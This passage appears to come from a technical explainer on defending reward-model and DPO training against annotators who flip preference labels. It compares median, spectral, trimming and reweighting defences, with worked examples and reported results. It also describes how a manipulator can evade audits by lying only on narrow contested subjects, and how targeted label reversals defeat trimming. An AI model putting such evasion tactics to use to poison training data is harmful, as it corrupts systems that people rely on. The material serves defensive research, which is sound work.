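Trusted relabelling is a more direct test. The developer takes a random sample of items and has staff, or new annotators unconnected to the first group, label them again. If 30% of the new group also prefer the detailed answer, the original minority probably reflects a real taste. If almost nobody does, the developer has reason to suspect the original labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits for a different reason, which is that annotators' standards drift over time. But if the new group all share one view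 of a contested subject, honest dissent will again look suspicious, so the group has to be as varied as the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn.

A manipulator can pass all these checks by labeling honestly almost always and lying only on a narrow subject where honest people already disagree. Suppose an annotator whose honest labels match the majority's on 80% of items reverses their labels on 1% of all items. Their overall agreement rate falls to 79.4%. With 1,000 labels, chance alone typically moves that rate by more than a percentage point, so neither M-MSR nor a trust weight would have much to detect.

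Auditing by subject works better against this than auditing by person. In the earlier example, 500 false labels lowered the share of labels favouring concise answers from 80% to 30% on 1,000 medical questions. A random audit of 1,000 items from the full 100,000 would include only about ten medical ones. If the developer instead relabelled 100 medical questions, about 80 of the new labels would favour the concise answer, compared with about 30 of the old ones. The difference would be obvious even though no annotator's record looked unusual, but the developer would have to know which subjects to check.

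## Can the filter be applied to the fitted reward model instead?

A developer could fit a small reward model to each annotator's labels and filter the fitted parameters, much as a sensor network filters readings. These parameters can take any value, so one annotator's model can stand out even though a single vote can't.

Suppose each small model scores answers only by conciseness, with one weight for how much the annotator values it. The weight is the Bradley–Terry reward gap between two answers that differ by one unit of conciseness. Four honest annotators have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so they pick the more concise of two such answers 55–62% of the time. A manipulated annotator picks it 99.3% of the time, which gives a weight of 5.0. Each of their votes looks ordinary on its own, but the weight is ten times the largest honest one.

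The five weights have a mean of 1.28 and a median of 0.4, while the honest annotators' weights have a mean of 0.35. As with ratings, the median stays within the range of the honest weights if fewer than half the annotators are manipulated.

The mean of the weights is easy to beat, however. If the developer fitted one model to all the labels, and each annotator supplied equally many, the weight would be 0.70. The manipulated annotator would supply only a fifth of the labels, and each label has a limited effect. Averaging separately fitted weights removes that limit, so the median is partly repairing damage that separate fitting made possible.

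### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn this idea into a complete method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable. The method assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and it has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's comparisons.
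2. Around each fit, mark out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that the labels leave plausible.
3. Choose one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and take the median feature by feature. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Train the AI system to maximise its expected reward under the least favourable of those medians.

The last step makes the method pessimistic, and the median spares the developer from choosing F.

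The aim is to make the method strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can get a better outcome by lying, whatever the others do. Summing the annotators' rewards isn't strategyproof. Suppose one annotator values only brevity, another values only warmth, and the AI system can answer in style P or style Q. P has half a unit of each quality, and Q has three-quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. The combined reward is 1 for P and 0.75 for Q, so the developer chooses P. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports about warmth cancel out, P's apparent total falls to 0.5, and the developer chooses Q. The lie raises the first annotator's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the true combined reward from 1 to 0.75.

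With other features, a single liar can cause an almost total loss, but preventing all such lies is also expensive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method has a worst-case loss of at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

on a scale where the best achievable average reward is about 1. With ten annotators, the method may therefore deliver only a tenth of the reward that was possible, however many labels it has.

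The proof treats the choice of an AI system as an election. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a deterministic voting rule can elect at least three candidates and nobody can manipulate it, then it must always elect one particular voter's favourite. That favourite may be worthless to the other k − 1 voters, even when another candidate would have pleased everybody. A related theorem extends the result to rules that involve chance.

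The median avoids this result only if we also assume that the developer can set each feature of the AI system's average answer independently of the others. The best system then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest, so only the sign of each median matters. An annotator who likes brevity gains nothing by reporting a weight of 5.0 instead of 0.5, because both are positive, and reporting a negative weight could only push the result toward longer answers.

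In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and an estimate can land on the wrong side of zero. Truth-telling is then only approximately the best strategy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most an annotator can gain by lying is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

where m is the number of comparisons the annotator judged and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the features. An annotator who judges only coding answers reveals nothing about how blunt medical advice should be, so κ is large. Annotators can't change κ by lying, since it depends on the items and not on the labels.

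Features of written answers are rarely independent. For example, the shortest possible answer can't also be the most thorough. When features trade off against each other, the size of each weight matters again, and the proof no longer shows that annotators can't gain by exaggerating.

The median can also misrepresent honest annotators. If one annotator gives weight only to accuracy, another only to brevity and a third only to warmth, the median weight of every feature is zero. The fitted reward then ignores all three qualities, although every median lies within the honest range. Adding annotators doesn't always help, because if 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the average is −0.2 but the median is 1, so the AI system pursues a feature that lowers average reward. The method's performance guarantee relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of annotators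 grows, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically but not when they are lopsided like this.

#### How many labels per annotator?

Estimating even one weight takes a fair number of labels. With 184 informative comparisons, about MultiPref's average per annotator, the estimate of a true weight of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.15, which is larger than the gaps between the honest weights in the first example. With 25 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.41, as large as the weight. A model with several hundred features has more weights than a typical MultiPref annotator has labels, so the labels can't determine them all.

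Adding annotators makes this requirement stricter. The guarantee limits the method's loss to the sum of two terms, again without constants and logarithms:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

The first term covers the difference between the median and the mean, and it shrinks with more annotators. The second term covers estimation error and grows with k, and its κ* factor measures coverage of the features that the best AI system would use. If the number of annotators doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The actual loss may be much smaller than this limit, but the work is purely theoretical and has no measurements to compare with it.

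### Removing voters by their pattern of votes

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) filters voters without fitting a model to each one. The voters compare pairs from a fixed list of objects, and the goal is to score every object. Honest voters all follow the same Bradley–Terry model. Malicious voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can coordinate.

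The method builds on Rank Centrality, an algorithm that simulates a walk that moves from each object towards those that beat it, then scores each object by how often the walk visits it. It works well with honest voters. But if a fixed fraction of voters always choose the worse object, its error can stay large no matter how many votes the developer collects.

Byzantine Spectral Ranking therefore removes suspicious votes first. It treats each object in turn:

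1. Ask a random group of voters to compare the object with each of its assigned partners.
2. Take one possible pattern of wins and losses against those partners, score each voter by how closely their votes match it, and find the median score.
3. Mark the voters who are far from the median. If there are more of them than chance would explain, discard their votes on this object.
4. Repeat the check for every other pattern.

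Suppose an object has ten partners of equal quality. An honest voter prefers it to all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. If 20 out of 200 voters do so, they are probably dishonest, even though each of their votes is unremarkable. The algorithm has to check every pattern of votes because attackers could promote the object against five partners and demote it against the other five, leaving its total number of wins normal.

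Checking every pattern becomes impractical as the number of partners grows. Ten partners have 1,024 patterns, 20 have about a million, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. The faster version splits the partners into small groups and checks the patterns within each. For 20 partners, two groups of ten require 2,048 checks instead of about a million. The running time of this version grows only with the square of the number of objects.

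Both versions need many votes on every pair because they judge voters by comparing them with others who answered the same questions. With too few voters, the developer can't locate the honest median or tell coordinated voting from chance agreement. If the malicious share is (1 − ε)/2, the slow version's guarantee requires at least 18d/ε² votes per pair, where d is the largest number of partners any object has. When d is ten, that is about 280 votes per pair if 10% of voters are malicious and 4,500 if 40% are. Public preference datasets usually have five or fewer votes per pair.

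The method tolerates any malicious share below one half, and Datar and colleagues prove that no method can do better. When a group is evenly split, either half could be the honest one, as with pooled ratings.

In simulations with 200 objects and 100 votes per pair, Rank Centrality's ranking was close to random when about 30% of voters always chose the worse object. The fast version did better than Rank Centrality against all four attacks that Datar and colleagues tried. Voters who all followed the same arbitrary order damaged it most, but its error was still about half that of Rank Centrality. In a second test, based on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the filter reduced the error in most cases but improved the order only slightly, since several kinds were almost equally popular.

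These tests used looser cut-offs than those in the proof. With the proof's cut-offs, the fast filter wouldn't remove anyone until the list had more than 10²¹ objects.

The filter is also poorly suited to datasets for training reward models. Most answers respond to one prompt and are compared with only one other answer, so the filter has a single vote to examine for each answer. The method would work better for ranking a short list of AI systems, but voters with sincere minority preferences would again look suspicious.

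### Dropping the labels that fit worst

Other methods disregard who supplied a label and filter comparisons across the whole dataset. They need neither annotator identities nor several labels per item.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a trimmed likelihood. If up to a fraction ε of N comparisons may be corrupt, they look for the weights θ and the subset S of comparisons that solve

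$$\max_{\theta}\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label}_i)$$

The algorithm fits a reward model, keeps the (1 − ε)N labels with the highest probability under the model, refits the model to those labels, and repeats until the fit stops improving. A false label is easy to find this way if similar comparisons contradict it.

Honest minority labels also fit the reward model poorly. Suppose all labels are honest, 80% favour concise answers, and the developer sets ε to 10%. The labels that fit worst are the votes for long answers, so the algorithm deletes half of them. This raises the concise share to 89% and the fitted reward gap from 1.39 to 2.08. Every deleted label comes from the minority, whereas ordinary trimming removes equal numbers of votes from each side.

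Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the final AI system can be than the best one. If the data cover every feature well, the limit is roughly proportional to ε. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, it is proportional to the square root or the fourth root of ε. For ε = 1%, those roots are 10% and 32%, before multiplying by constants that grow with the number of features. The attacker in these proofs is stronger than a manipulated annotator, because it can change the answers as well as the labels. Their experiments were preliminary simulations in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares, and they left language models to future work.

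The method of Bukharin and colleagues, called R³M, reduces the influence of suspicious labels instead of deleting them. Its correction to a comparison's reward gap, δᵢ, carries a penalty of λ|δᵢ|. Let gᵢ be the reward of the answer that the annotator chose minus the reward of the other. The best correction is

$$\delta_i=\max\left\{\ln\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right)-g_i,\;0\right\}$$

The correction is zero for a label that already fits the model well, and just large enough for a label that contradicts the model to limit that label's influence on the reward gap to λ. Without the correction, that influence approaches 1 as the label becomes less plausible.

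This is gentler than deletion, but it can have the same side effect. When many honest labels split 80 to 20, setting λ to 0.5 weakens the minority's votes and raises the fitted gap from 1.39 to 1.95. Setting λ to 0.8 or above does not affect this split, but it does less against false labels.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M recovers the true rewards if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Labels from manipulated annotators wouldn't normally meet that condition. If these annotators always supply 5% of the labels, the number of bad labels grows as fast as the dataset, and the part of the error bound that comes from bad labels never shrinks to zero.

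Bukharin and colleagues also tested R³M on a language model. They combined it with DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on two human preference datasets, without adding any errors. They then used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the model's answers from before and after preference training.

| Training method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |
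| DPO, then retraining without low-margin pairs | 55.1% | 62.6% |

R³M applied a correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels. Claude's judgements matched those labels less often than the rest, which suggests that many were mistakes, although an AI judge may favour the same responses as the majority. R³M also did better than plain DPO when Bukharin and colleagues flipped labels at random, but they did not test a coordinated attack on the language model.

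Their simulated robots faced something closer to one. When 12.5% of labels were wrong, all on the pairs with the clearest difference, a running robot trained with R³M earned 87% of the reward it would have earned with the true reward function, compared with 84% for standard training. With 25% wrong, both methods did poorly, earning 21% and 9%.

### Trim-K: dropping the pairs that could do most harm

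A filter that looks for implausible labels will also flag honest disagreement. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) avoids this by ignoring the labels when choosing which comparisons to remove. Its method, Trim-K Robust-DPO, removes the K comparisons whose reversal could change training most, whether or not anyone has reversed them.

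The method relies on a property of DPO models that score answers with a fixed list of features. Let vᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features. Reversing the label on that pair always changes its training gradient by βvᵢ, where β is a constant the developer sets, and this stays true throughout training. The size of the possible damage is therefore

$$s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$$

Pairs of very different answers score higher than pairs of nearly identical ones. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers only reverses the direction of vᵢ, so an attacker can't alter the score by changing the label. The developer computes all the scores once, deletes the K pairs with the highest scores, and trains on the rest.

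If honest annotators are divided in the same way on high-scoring and low-scoring pairs, the method leaves the majority's margin unchanged on average, so an 80–20 split stays 80–20. However, it deletes the comparisons between the most different answers, which may be the most informative.

#### The error bound

Put the N scores in descending order, s₁ to s_N. If an attacker reverses at most K labels, the training gradient differs from the gradient on the full, honest dataset by at most

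$$\underbrace{B}_{\text{defence bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{K+1}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

The defence bias B is the error that comes from deleting data, and it would exist without any attack. The second term covers reversed labels that remain in the dataset. It depends on the highest score left after trimming, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the rule and reverses only pairs just below the cut-off. Yang and colleagues also show that

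$$B\le\frac{K\,s_{K+1}+s_1+\dots+s_K}{N}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2, the others have a score of 0.5, and K is 100. Without a defence, an attacker could shift the gradient by up to 0.2. Trimming lowers that maximum to 0.056, but the defence itself could introduce a bias of up to 0.25.

The bound on the total error is never lower than the bound without a defence, because the formula for B already includes the full undefended attack, (s₁ + … + s_K)/N. Trimming improves the worst case only if its actual bias is well below the value this formula gives, as it is when the deleted pairs would have affected the model in much the same way as the others. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the bound shows their method is better than others.

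They also study a version that penalises the model for moving away from its starting parameters. The penalty limits how far any remaining false labels can move the model, but it also limits how much the model can learn from honest ones.

#### What happened in tests

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. An existing small model turned each prompt and response into 384 fixed numbers, and DPO learned one weight for each number. The resulting system assigns probabilities to 100 candidate responses but can't write new ones. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and those of a system trained with DPO on the honest labels. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

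| Attack | No defence | Trim-K | Penalty only | Trim-K and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 30% of labels reversed at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| The 30% with the highest scores reversed | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| 30% reversed to reach a chosen target | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.130 | 0.118 |

Trim-K looks best in the third row because that attack reversed exactly the pairs that the method deletes. The remaining 0.018 is entirely defence bias, since Trim-K produced the same figure when the developer deleted 30% of the pairs from an unattacked dataset. In the first row, K was correctly set to zero.

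The targeted attack chose labels for their combined direction rather than their individual size. Only 42% of the reversed labels were on deleted pairs, so about a quarter of the remaining labels were still false. Trimming alone was worse than no defence. Trimming with the penalty helped, but most of the improvement came from the penalty. Two existing methods designed for changes in the data did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107.

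In smaller tests on three datasets, including HH-RLHF, the penalised version beat plain DPO when a targeted attack reversed 20% or 30% of labels. When the attack reversed 5%, the defence did more harm than the attack. Overestimating K without the penalty also did harm. With 20% of HH-RLHF's labels reversed, the divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 when Trim-K deleted 32% of the pairs.

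Most reward models learn their own features, so the effect of reversing a label changes during training and the proof no longer applies. Yang and colleagues did not train a language model, but they tried a small neural network on top of the fixed numbers and saw a similar pattern under the targeted attack: 0.213 with no defence, 0.297 with Trim-K, 0.141 with the penalty and 0.115 with both.

Annotators with randomly assigned items would receive only some of the highest-scoring pairs, so they couldn't carry out the attack that Trim-K handles best.

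### How the methods compare

| Method | What it filters | What the developer must be able to bound | Data needed per annotator | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Each annotator's fitted weights | Manipulated annotators, at under half, to keep each weight in the honest range | Many comparisons that cover all the features | None; theory only |
| Byzantine Spectral Ranking | Voters with unusual patterns | Malicious voters, at under half | Votes on all of an object's partners, with many voters per pair | None; simulated votes and sushi rankings |
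| Trimmed likelihood | Labels that fit the model worst | The fraction of corrupt comparisons | No minimum | None; grid-world simulations |
| R³M | The influence of labels that fit badly | Bad labels, which must grow more slowly than the dataset | No minimum | Llama-2 7B, with original and randomly flipped labels |
| Trim-K Robust-DPO | Pairs whose reversal could matter most | The number of reversed labels, K | No minimum | Real preference data, but no language model trained |
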